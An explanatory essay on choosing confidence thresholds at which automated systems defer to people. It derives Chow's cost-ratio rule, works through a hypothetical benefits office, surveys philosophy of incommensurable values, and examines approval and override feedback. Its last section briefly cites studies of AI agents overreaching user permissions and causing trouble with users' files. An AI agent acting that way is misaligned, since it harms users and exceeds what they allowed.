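# Setting abstention thresholds when error and deferral costs are incommensurable and people can only accept or reject

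## How a ratio of costs sets the point of deferral

An abstention threshold is the confidence level below which an automated system abstains, meaning that it does not act on a case or answer it. If a person then decides the case, the abstention is a deferral. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) gives the example of a bank's telephone system, which may cancel a credit card by mistake if it misjudges a call and can avoid that risk by switching to a human operator.

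A threshold set too low lets through errors that a person would have caught, and one set too high makes people spend time confirming decisions that were right anyway. The standard method divides the cost of a deferral by the cost of an error and sets the threshold from that ratio. This is simple and, under its assumptions, optimal, but it needs both costs on one numerical scale. It is doubtful that they can be put on one when an error harms somebody and a deferral takes twenty minutes of staff time. People also don't state these costs when they can only accept or reject what a system proposes.

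### Confidence, coverage and selective risk

The system's confidence in a case, p, is its estimate of the probability that its decision on that case is right. For a language model, one signal of this probability is how much its answers agree when it is asked the same question several times. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) use this signal in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* but warn that strong agreement does not guarantee a correct answer.

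Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often predictions are right, so nine in ten predictions given confidence 0.9 are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) traces the strict version to a 1982 paper by Dawid. It should rain on about 30% of the days when a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 30%, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

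The system acts when p is at least the threshold, τ, and defers when p is lower. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) formally defines two measures of the outcome. Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A system that acts on 800 cases out of 1,000 and gets 30 of those 800 wrong has a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 3.75%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if confidence is calibrated, normally lowers selective risk as well, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much coverage to give up for a lower selective risk.

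### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that an error costs c_E, a deferral costs c_D, and a correct action costs nothing. Suppose also that the person who receives a deferred case always decides it correctly.

If the system acts, it is right with probability p, at no cost, and wrong with probability 1 − p, at a cost of c_E. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p)·c_E. Deferring costs c_D whatever the confidence. Acting is at least as good as deferring when

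(1 − p)·c_E ≤ c_D

Dividing both sides by c_E gives 1 − p ≤ c_D/c_E, and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − c_D/c_E

Now let R stand for c_E/c_D, the number of deferrals that one error is taken to be as bad as. R is the exchange rate between the two, and the threshold is

τ = 1 − 1/R

When p equals τ exactly, acting and deferring have the same expected cost, and as Franc and colleagues note, the system may do either.

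Only the ratio of the costs enters the formula. An office that puts an error at 400 euros and a deferral at 50 has an exchange rate of 8 and a threshold of 0.875. If it counts staff time instead and arrives at 160 minutes and 20 minutes, the exchange rate and the threshold stay the same. Nobody needs to know what an error costs in absolute terms, but somebody still has to judge how many deferrals are as bad as one error.

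The rule is usually named after C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters. Chow derived it in two steps. The first, in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957), dealt with a machine that read business documents printed in magnetic ink and could either identify a character or reject it as ambiguous. Each combination of true character and machine decision had its own weight, in dollars or units of utility, and the best system had the lowest expected total. Chow wrote that the weighting "is a datum of the problem and is given in advance".

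The simple form followed thirteen years later. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, gave every error the same cost W_e, every rejection the same cost W_r and every correct reading the same cost W_c. The machine should then reject a character when the probability of its best guess is below 1 − t, where

t = (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c)

When W_c is zero, t is c_D/c_E, or 1/R, and Chow's cut-off is the τ derived above. The longer formula also covers cases where correct actions have a cost. If a correct action costs 2, a deferral 7 and an error 42, we subtract the cost of a correct action from the other two, which leaves 5 and 40 and an exchange rate of 8. The dependence on relative costs immediately became standard knowledge. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states it in one sentence and cites Chow.

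The threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens. It is 0.5 at an exchange rate of 2, 0.75 at 4, 0.9 at 10 and 0.99 at 100. On a question with only two possible answers, a system that picks the likelier one is always at least 50% confident. At any exchange rate below 2 it should therefore never defer, because even a coin toss has a lower expected loss than a review.

### A worked example

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims, and a system can either decide each one or pass it to a caseworker. The system's confidence is calibrated and takes one of five values.

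| Confidence | Claims | Errors if the system acts | Deferrals needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.97 | 200 | 6 | 33.3 |
| 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |

If the system acts on everything, it makes 90 errors. The cost-ratio rule gives the following results at three exchange rates, with the total cost counted in deferrals.

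| Exchange rate R | Threshold τ | System acts on | Errors | Deferrals | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 900 | 50 | 100 | 90% | 5.6% | 300 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 800 | 30 | 200 | 80% | 3.75% | 440 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 600 | 10 | 400 | 60% | 1.7% | 600 |

At an exchange rate of 8, for example, 30 errors count as 240 deferrals, and the 200 actual deferrals bring the total to 440. The total would have been 500 if the system had also acted on the claims at 0.80, and 480 if it had also deferred the claims at 0.90. Following the rule gives the lowest total of the three without anyone computing the other two.

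The point of deferral is found by comparing the exchange rate, R, with the last column of the first table. Deferring a claim at confidence p avoids 1 − p of an error on average, so avoiding one error takes 1/(1 − p) deferrals. That is 2.5 deferrals at a confidence of 0.60 and 100 at 0.99. The office should keep deferring claims, starting with the least confident, as long as this number stays below R. Chow proved the general version, which is that the curve plotting the error rate against the rejection rate has a slope of size t at any point, so each further reduction in errors takes more rejections than the one before. In the example, the claims fall into groups that share a confidence level, so every exchange rate between 5 and 10 leads to the same 200 deferrals as a rate of 8.

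The figure of 90 errors and the other error counts in the tables follow from the confidence levels alone, so nobody had to check any claims. Chow saw a practical use in this, since a recognition machine's rejections could be counted without the human inspection needed to find its errors. The accuracy of these counts depends on how well calibrated the confidence levels are.

A threshold limits the chance of error on each claim the system acts on, but it doesn't fix the error rate across those claims, called the selective risk. At an exchange rate of 20, the system acts on any claim with at most a 5% chance of error, but its selective risk is 1.7% because most of the claims it acts on lie well above the threshold. Chow's analysis implies that selective risk can never exceed 1/R, where R is the exchange rate. How far below that limit it falls depends on the mix of cases, so two offices with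 the same threshold can have quite different error rates.

### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes that confidence is calibrated, costs are the same for every case, the reviewer is always right, and somebody supplies a single exchange rate.

Miscalibration does damage when it puts cases on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the 200 claims at confidence 0.90 are right only 80% of the time. At an exchange rate of 8, the system still acts on them, and the resulting 40 errors are as bad as 320 deferrals, so deferring all 200 would have been better. If the 400 claims at 0.99 are really right 95% of the time, errors in that group rise from 4 to 20, but acting is still better than deferring. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the true probability lies, so precise probability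 estimates matter mostly near the threshold.

Errors of this kind are common in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of land images from several remote sensors, found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and that a separate threshold for each class of image worked better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that language models can lose calibration in the training that follows their initial training on text. It reproduces OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after that initial training.

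Even a perfectly calibrated system can make worse decisions than it would with finer estimates. Suppose the 200 claims at 0.90 are really two groups that the system can't tell apart, 100 on which it is right 99% of the time and 100 on which it is right 81% of the time. The average is 90%, so the confidence is calibrated. At an exchange rate of 8, the system acts on all 200 and makes 20 errors on average, which are as bad as 160 deferrals. With finer estimates, it would act on the first group and defer the second, and the expected one error and 100 deferrals would be as bad as 108 deferrals. Mao and colleagues report a related result by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who found that putting a threshold on a learned system's confidence is generally not the best way to abstain unless the system already makes the best possible prediction for every input.

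Chow knew that treating costs as equal across cases was a simplification. The 1957 paper allowed that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, and the short formula of 1970 holds only if such distinctions are dropped. Mao and colleagues likewise define a cost of abstaining that may vary from case to case, then hold it constant to simplify the presentation. The simplification is a large one in the benefits office, where a wrong decision may stop a family's rent support or overpay someone by three euros. The derivation still works if each case has its own exchange rate. At confidence 0.90, the system should act on a claim with an exchange rate of 4 and defer one with an exchange rate of 20. But the office then has to supply many exchange rates instead of one.

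The cost of a deferral can also vary for a reason unrelated to the claim. Saketos and colleagues study a language model that passes questions to a limited pool of experts. Each deferred question lengthens the wait for those behind it, so the cost of deferring it includes that extra waiting. The best policy still uses a threshold of 1 − (cost of deferral)/(cost of error), but recomputes it from the time remaining and the length of the queue. If a backlog doubled the cost of a review in the benefits office, an exchange rate of 8 would fall to 4, and the threshold would drop from 0.875 to 0.75.

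The infallible reviewer is the easiest assumption to relax. Saketos and colleagues keep it, with experts who always give the correct answer. Two other papers supply the pieces for doing without it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that when deferring carries no charge of its own, the system should act if it is at least as likely to be right as the best available expert. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) adds a consultation fee to the expert's expected loss. Put together, they say that if a reviewer errs on a share h of cases, a deferral costs c_D plus h·c_E. Acting is then at least as good when

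(1 − p)·c_E ≤ c_D + h·c_E

and the threshold becomes

τ = 1 − 1/R − h

Each percentage point of reviewer error lowers the threshold by one percentage point. Suppose caseworkers get 6% of all claims wrong. At an exchange rate of 20, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.89, and the system should now act on the 200 claims at 0.90. It makes 30 errors on the 800 claims it decides, the caseworkers make 12 on the other 200, and the total cost is 1,040. Keeping the old threshold would produce 34 errors instead of 42, but it would require 400 reviews, for a total cost of 1,080.

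Using a single value of h is a simplification, since claims that are hard for the system may well be hard for people too. Suppose the caseworkers are wrong on 45% of the claims to which the system gives 0.60. At an exchange rate of 20, deferring such a claim costs 0.5 of an error and acting costs 0.4, so the system should decide even these claims itself. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the general point that deferral is useful only to the extent that the expert handles the case better than the model. Under the formula, deferral is worthwhile only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than 1/R.

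None of these corrections changes the exchange rate. Raising the rate from 4 to 20 gives the office's caseworkers 300 more reviews and spares its claimants 40 errors, and no fact about the claims or the system's accuracy determines which rate is right. Most research on deferral treats that choice as already made. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), earlier studies largely assume that the costs of consulting experts are specified or easy to query. In the model of Saketos and colleagues, the algorithm has to learn the language model's accuracy but is given the costs of errors, reviews and waiting from the outset.

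Tests of language models show the same division of labour. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes that a test should state its threshold τ in the instructions. A correct answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores nothing, and a wrong answer loses τ/(1 − τ) points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above τ. This is the cost-ratio rule applied to test scores. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses one point and an error loses 1/(1 − τ), which is R. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the paper) and an exchange rate R of 4. The paper concedes that the ideal penalty would reflect likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It accepts thresholds that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random", provided that the test states them.

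*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) builds a mathematical theory on this scoring scheme to determine how many examples a system must learn from to come close to a perfect score, and how much the option of abstaining helps. On questions with two possible answers, abstaining doesn't help at thresholds up to 0.5, and above that it can reduce the expected loss by a factor of at most R/2. The results cover every threshold from zero to the limit at which errors are forbidden, and all of them take the threshold, and with it the penalty for an error, as an input.

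## Errors and deferrals without a common measure

The cost-ratio rule needs a single exchange rate, R, and an office may be unable to name one for four reasons. Sometimes its costs are merely in different units. Suppose the benefits office spends 120 euros to recover a wrong payment and 20 minutes of a caseworker's time on a review. If that time costs 45 euros an hour, a review costs 15 euros and R is 8.

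Sometimes a rate exists but nobody knows it. The office may never have recorded what it spends on recovering wrong payments, but it could find out by keeping records for a few months.

People may also know their own rates and disagree. The head of finance may think an error is as bad as 4 deferrals, while an adviser to claimants thinks it is as bad as 20. Either could set a threshold alone, but they have no agreed way to set one together.

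Suppose a single official knows how each wrong decision affects a family and how each review burdens the caseworkers, has nobody to disagree with, and still can't derive a single rate from these facts. Any rate from 4 to 20 seems defensible, but none seems correct. Errors and deferrals are incommensurable in this case, meaning that they lack a common scale for trading amounts of one against the other. More data wouldn't help, and a vote would give the official a rate to use but wouldn't make it correct. In practice these difficulties overlap. The staff time that an error wastes is easy to convert into reviews, but a family's missed rent is not.

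### Incommensurable values and incomparable options

Incommensurability is a relation between values, such as sparing claimants from errors and sparing caseworkers' time, while incomparability is a relation between options. Two policies are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Usage varies. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls such options incommensurable and reserves "incomparable" for options between which no positive relation holds.

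Options can be comparable even when the values behind them are incommensurable. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a post about training language models on human feedback, gives an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Justice and mercy may share no scale, yet a state's policy of proportional punishment does more for its political legitimacy than a parking attendant's merciful decision not to write a ticket. In the benefits office, a policy with 10 errors and 100 deferrals is better than one with 50 errors and 400 deferrals because it has fewer of both. Some trade-offs are also easy to judge, since hardly anyone would accept 300 extra deferrals to prevent a single error.

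The parking example depends on the phrase "political legitimacy". Political legitimacy is what Chang calls the covering consideration, the respect in which we compare two things. With respect to workload alone, the policy with fewer deferrals is always better. The comparison becomes difficult when the office asks which policy is better overall.

### The small-improvement test

In the worked example, the cost-ratio rule selects policy A at an exchange rate of 20 and policy B at a rate of 4. Policy A makes 10 errors and 400 deferrals, while policy B makes 50 errors and 100 deferrals. An official studies both and ranks neither above the other. The policies may be equally good, and there is a way to check whether they are.

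Suppose a policy, A+, improves on A by needing only 395 deferrals, with the same 10 errors. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, and the official should prefer it. If the official still ranks neither A+ nor B above the other, A and B were not equally good.

| Policy | Errors | Deferrals | Total cost at R = 4 | At R = 7.5 | At R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 400 | 440 | 475 | 600 |
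| A+ | 10 | 395 | 435 | 470 | 595 |
| B | 50 | 100 | 300 | 475 | 1,100 |

Someone who ranks policies by a known exchange rate can't respond as this official does. A and B have the same total cost only at a rate of 7.5, and any improvement to A, however small, would break that tie. At that rate, A+ has a total cost 5 deferrals lower than B's.

Chang named this the small-improvement argument, but it is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version about preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied the idea to someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, for whom a slightly better legal career would not settle the choice. The argument is against completeness, a standard axiom of decision theory. A ranking is complete if, for any two options,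 it puts one above the other or ranks them equally.

### Whether a choice reveals a price

The office has to adopt some policy, so suppose the official picks A over B. This prevents 40 errors but adds 300 deferrals, or 7.5 deferrals for each error prevented. Anyone who picks A to minimise total cost must therefore think an error is at least as bad as 7.5 deferrals. But the choice alone doesn't show that the official thinks this, because the official may not be minimising total cost.

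If the official had picked B, the same calculation would have given a rate of at most 7.5, and it would have given one of these two bounds even if the official had chosen by tossing a coin. Since the calculation yields an implied rate whatever the official picks, getting one is no evidence that a rate existed beforehand.

A series of choices would be better evidence. An official with a rate of 12 should prefer A to B when A needs fewer than 580 deferrals, and B when A needs more. The official should also switch at about the same number next week. An official without a rate might hesitate across a range of hundreds of deferrals, or switch at a different number each time.

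Choosing may also create an exchange rate between errors and deferrals. Chang holds that when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, people can create new ones by committing themselves to an option. An official who picks A out of a commitment to claimants might then have a rate of at least 7.5, having had none before. The philosopher John Broome points out in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* that choosing won't always create a rate. Chang herself accepts that people can drift into a decision without committing to anything, and an official who drifts into A would still have no rate afterwards.

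### What explains the missing preference

Philosophers disagree about why the small improvement makes no difference. Epistemicists hold that a correct ranking exists but we don't know it. In the office, this would mean a true exchange rate exists. The five deferrals saved by A+ then matter only if that rate lies between 7.375 and 7.5, because at any other rate A and A+ fall on the same side of B. An official with only a rough idea of the rate has little reason to change position, so the test can't show whether the rate is unknown or doesn't exist.

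Epistemicism keeps the cost-ratio rule and makes choosing a threshold a problem of estimation. But it is hard to say what would make 7.9 the correct rate rather than 7.8. Someone who doesn't know how often a forecaster is right can check the forecasts against the weather, whereas the official already knows what errors and reviews do to people, and it is unclear what further fact would settle the rate.

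Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with colours ranging from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some are definitely not, and some are borderline. He argues that "better than" has the same kind of borderline cases, and analyses them using supervaluation. On this theory, a vague word has many exact versions, or sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them.

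In the office example, we can treat each exchange rate from 4 to 20 as a sharpening. "A is better than B" is true at rates above 7.5 and false at lower ones, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But "either one policy is better or they are equally good" is true at every rate, so it is definitely true and completeness still holds.

Broome's original argument relied on what he called the collapsing principle. If X is definitely no better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is no better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely no better than France, and it is borderline whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore makes France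 definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China makes France definitely not large. Broome considers the example contrived but sound.

He relies more on gradation. If B needed 60 deferrals instead of 100, it would be better than A at rates up to 8.5 instead of 7.5, so it would be closer to being better than A overall. Vagueness explains this, because B is better on more sharpenings. If B were instead definitely neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as A in both versions, its standing relative to A would seem unchanged. Broome considers this evidence inconclusive. Elson defends the vagueness view without the collapsing principle in a separate article.

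Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that options like A and B can stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls parity. On her view parity is a way of comparing, so she would not call such options incomparable. Her main argument is the chaining argument, which can be applied to the office. A policy with 10 errors and 950 deferrals is worse than B even at a rate of 20, so the two are comparable. Removing one deferral is a small change along a single dimension, and Chang's premise is that such a change can't make comparable options incomparable. After 550 such steps the policy becomes A, which must therefore be comparable with B. If the small-improvement test has ruled out the three familiar relations, a fourth must hold.

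The chaining argument looks like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must still be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects on these grounds that the argument depends on the vagueness of "comparable with". Chang denies that the expression is vague. The dispute matters to her because she thinks that a choice between options that can't be compared may have no justification, whereas reasons still bear on a choice between options on a par. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, broadly agrees with the philosopher Joshua Gert that it is rationally permissible to choose either of two options on a par.

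Gert proposed giving each option a range of values and calling one option better only if its whole range lies above the other's. In the office's figures, at rates from 4 to 20, the total cost of A runs from 440 to 600 and that of A+ from 435 to 595. The ranges overlap, so by Gert's rule A+ isn't better than A, even though it saves five deferrals and adds no errors. Chang rejects Gert's model for failing basic requirements on comparisons. Comparing the two policies at the same rate fixes the problem in this example, because A+ has the lower total cost at every rate.

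Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) also compare options one ranking at a time in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*. On their view, criteria often have no fixed exchange rates, only a range of admissible weights. Each admissible set of weights produces a complete ranking that a person may permissibly hold. One option is better than another if every permissible ranking puts it higher. If the rankings disagree, neither option is better and they are not equally good.

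With permissible rates from 4 to 20, A is better than B only if it needs fewer than 260 deferrals, and worse only if it needs more than 900, so saving 5 deferrals, or even 100, doesn't change how they compare. The model explains the failed test without relying on an unknown fact or a vague word, and the official can use it to work out how large an improvement would have to be to change the comparison.

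Hájek and Rabinowicz add that incommensurability comes in degrees. Einstein and Bach may be impossible to rank for genius, Einstein and Schumann are easier to rank, and Einstein clearly beats Salieri. They measure the degree by the share of permissible rankings that agree. This measure works less well for the office because the share depends on how we spread the weight. A beats B on 78% of rates if we weight rates from 4 to 20 evenly, but on only 42% of the corresponding thresholds, from 0.75 to 0.95, if we weight those evenly instead. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow unequal weights and choose them to fit judgments that people already accept, but an official torn between A and B has no such judgment to offer. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, consider degrees a step forward but find that they solve a central puzzle of population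 ethics only with serious drawbacks.

This model represents a torn individual and a divided committee in the same way. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury, or to conflicting jurors inside one person's head. The same set of rates can therefore represent the head of finance and the claimants' adviser, each with a definite view, or one official who has no definite view. Hájek and Rabinowicz also acknowledge that a defender of vagueness could reuse their mathematics by treating the rankings as sharpenings. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, shows how one model can accommodate both incommensurability and vagueness. For instance, it may be vague whether a rate of 21 is permissible.

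### Two choices that no single rate supports

The accounts imply different judgments of a sequence of choices that Broome bases on an example by Jean-Paul Sartre. A student in occupied France can stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. One day he turns down a fairly safe passage, and the next day he accepts a more dangerous one. Neither choice looks wrong, yet the passage he accepts is worse than the one he turned down.

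The benefits office can do the same. In January it chooses A over B, when B would mean 50 errors and 100 deferrals. By June, B would mean 50 errors and 110 deferrals, and the office switches to it anyway. It now has 10 more deferrals than the option it turned down in January, with the same number of errors. No single rate justifies both choices, since the January choice makes sense only at 7.5 or more deferrals per error and the June choice only at 7.25 or fewer.

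On Broome's account, the office definitely made a mistake, because at every rate at least one of its choices was wrong, though there may be no answer as to which. If the policies were definitely neither better nor worse than each other, both choices were permissible, and it is hard to say what the office did wrong. Rabinowicz would say the fault lies in the combination of choices, since no permissible ranking puts both A above B and the worse version of B above A. Broome replies that the chooser's preferences may have changed between the two choices, which need not be irrational. Whichever account is right, an office that treats each revision of its threshold as a fresh choice can end up with a policy worse than one it rejected.

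### The case for a single scale

An office that applies one exchange rate throughout avoids that outcome, which is an argument for a complete ranking even if the rate is partly arbitrary. Other arguments for completeness come from language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl among those who hold that our concepts rule out gaps in such rankings. On one version of this view, logic alone guarantees that when we compare two things for any quality, one has at least as much of it as the other. If so, one of the two policies must be at least as good as the other, even if it is hard to see which.

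A complete ranking doesn't guarantee a constant exchange rate between errors and deferrals, however. An official could rank every pair of policies and still think the fiftieth error worse than the fifth. Another might accept any number of deferrals to prevent one error, which James Griffin called trumping. That official has a complete ranking but no finite R, so the system could act only when there was no chance of error. The cost-ratio rule needs the stronger assumption that the total cost is R times the number of errors plus the number of deferrals.

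A practical argument is also that people who decline to state a rate still use one. In *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a correct decision a value of 1, a deferral 0 and an error −k. They show that people who compare models by accuracy alone implicitly set k to zero, often without realising it, and call this probably "one of the worst choices possible". On their scale R is 1 + k, so setting k to zero treats an error as no worse than a deferral. This argument is a good reason to state a rate openly, but like the official's choice of A, it shows only that a rate is implied, not that anybody held it.

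### A survey that put both on one scale

If errors and deferrals had no common measure at all, people should struggle to rate them together. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked 160 regular social media users to do so, 24 in a pilot and 136 in the main study. Participants rated decisions that a fictional platform's detection system made about 40 real posts, half of them hateful. The system flagged a post as hateful and ranked it lower, left it alone, or passed it to a moderator, who would review it within 24 hours while it stayed visible.

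Participants first said whether they agreed with each decision, disagreed or felt neutral, and then how strongly. Half of the main group used magnitude estimation, a method from research on the senses in which people assign any positive number. For example, a sound that seems twice as loud as another should get twice the number. This half practised on the lengths of lines. The other half used a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted disagreement as negative and divided each person's magnitude estimates by that person's largest. They then took the median for each post and averaged the medians for each kind of outcome. They measured agreement among participants with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

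| Outcome | Magnitude estimation | Agreement among participants | 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful post flagged | 18.15 | 0.07 | 77.00 |
| Harmless post left alone | 36.32 | 0.10 | 86.31 |
| Harmless post flagged | −16.69 | 0.39 | −51.00 |
| Hateful post missed | −28.08 | 0.92 | −62.43 |
| Decision passed to a moderator | −4.82 | −0.31 | −16.37 |

Both groups ranked the outcomes in the same order, and the ratings of individual posts correlated at 0.98 across the two scales. Missing a hateful post was rated worse than flagging a harmless one, although the paper's discussion gives the reverse order. Agreement across all outcomes was 0.78 with magnitude estimation and 0.44 on the 100-point scale. So people can rate errors and deferrals on the same scale when asked, and they broadly agree that a deferral is a mild nuisance and an error is worse.

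The ratings give much weaker support for a definite exchange rate. If we count only the negative ratings, a missed hateful post is as bad as 5.8 deferrals by magnitude estimation and 3.8 on the 100-point scale, which would give thresholds of 0.83 and 0.74. Participants also disagreed most about how to rate the deferral, and R counts errors in deferrals. If the deferral's rating were half as large, the rate of 5.8 would double and the threshold would rise from 0.83 to 0.91.

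A larger uncertainty is whether to count the value of correct decisions, which participants' ratings don't determine. Lammerts and colleagues applied the magnitude estimates to three hate-speech classifiers. With all five ratings included, the best policy was to defer nothing on posts from the same source as the training data. Participants valued correct decisions so highly that giving up the chance of one by deferring was rarely worthwhile. The researchers then set the value of correct decisions to zero, reasoning that users may simply expect them. The best thresholds rose from 0.5 to about 0.8, and the classifiers deferred between 20% and 32% of posts.

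The participants also took the position of users, for whom a deferral means a delay. The researchers acknowledge that this leaves out much of the burden on the moderators who have to read the posts. The equivalent in the benefits office would be to ask claimants about waiting times without asking caseworkers about their workload.

The ratings also don't show that participants had an exchange rate before the survey. Participants were told to give a number whenever they agreed or disagreed, and a person without a settled rate can still do that. They could answer "neutral" to each decision, but nobody had to say how many delays would be as bad as one missed post. To detect a missing rate, a survey would have to offer pairs of policies like A and B, accept "neither is better" as an answer, and then slightly improve one policy to see whether the answer changed.

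## What an accept or reject answer reveals

The participants in that survey gave a number for every decision they disagreed with. People who work with an automated system usually only accept or reject what it proposes, and an office can collect thousands of these answers without asking anyone for an exchange rate, R. How much the answers reveal about R depends on which question people were answering, what they had seen, and whether they had a preference to report.

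### Four points at which people say yes or no

| Feedback | What the person has seen | Question | Cases with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | The proposed decision | Is it right, and may it go ahead? | Claims on which the system acts without asking |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The result | Is it good enough? | Deferred claims, and results that nobody rates |
| Override | An action under way, or a finished decision | Is it bad enough to step in? | Claims that nobody watches or checks |
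| Verdict on a deferral | A deferred claim, after deciding it | Should the system have asked? | Claims on which the system acted |

By the time a caseworker approves a proposal, the system has already interrupted them and taken up the time a deferral requires. On the 200 claims at confidence 0.90, a careful caseworker would approve the 180 correct decisions and reject the 20 wrong ones, whether they thought an error was as bad as 4 deferrals or 20. These answers help the office check the system's calibration but contain no information about R. A hurried caseworker who sees the 0.90 and approves without opening the file reveals something about R, because skipping the check makes sense only if an error is no worse than 10 checks. But the office can't distinguish the two caseworkers' approvals, because its records show the same "yes" for both.

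A user who approves every request may still want to be asked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as running commands or sending messages) could run them without asking in future. Yan (2026) tested how people supervise such agents in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, where 113 people without a software background oversaw an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Thirty-five of them first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent later proposed to phone an airport to confirm a flight, all 31 participants who had chosen "ask" for outgoing communication approved the call.

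An approval can also mean more than one thing. Yan distinguishes whether the task called for an action from whether the person wants the agent to take it without asking. For example, a ride to the airport may be part of the task, but the user may still want to confirm the booking. Rejections are ambiguous too, because a person may be rejecting a single action or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between these two kinds of rejection.

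Sometimes the person can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. A caseworker who sees only a claim number and an amount is in much the same position.

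People give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after seeing the result, so they can judge what the system did. But they choose their own standard, and their ratings may not match the office's definition of an error. For example, a claimant may give a thumbs-down to a correct refusal and a thumbs-up to an overpayment, while a caseworker may accept a three-euro mistake as good enough.

An override system records only rejections. When nobody steps in, the person may have agreed with the decision, missed the mistake, or thought it too small to be worth reversing. The number of overrides also depends on how closely people watch. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Yet interruptions rise with experience, from about 5% to 9% of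 work steps. An office that saw overrides nearly double might conclude that its system was getting worse, when in fact its staff had switched from approving decisions to watching them.

A person who accepts or rejects a deferral is judging directly whether it was worth their time, but hindsight distorts that judgment. At an exchange rate of 8, the system defers 200 claims, 100 at confidence 0.80 and 100 at 0.60. It would have decided 140 of them correctly. A caseworker who judged each deferral by how the claim turned out would call 70% of them unnecessary, although deferring all 200 has the lowest total cost at that rate. A better question is whether the system should defer a claim when its confidence is 0.80. Even then, caseworkers judge only claims below the threshold. Their verdicts can show that the threshold is too high but not that it is too low, because the errors caused by a low threshold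 are in claims that no caseworker sees.

### A direction without a size

Suppose the office avoids these problems by asking its officials whether the system should act on the 200 claims at 0.90. Acting would lead to 20 errors, and not acting would lead to 200 deferrals. An official who wants the lowest total cost says yes if R is below 10 and no if it is above 10.

| Official's rate R | Cost of acting, in deferrals | Cost of deferring | Answer | Amount at stake |
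|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 200 | Yes | 160 |
| 9 | 180 | 200 | Yes | 20 |
| 12 | 240 | 200 | No | 40 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 200 | No | 800 |

The official with a rate of 9 barely cares about the outcome and the one with a rate of 2 cares a good deal, but they give the same answer. Counting votes also ignores how much each official cares. Six officials with a rate of 9 would outvote four with a rate of 30, even though the ten rates average 17.4, which is high enough to justify deferring.

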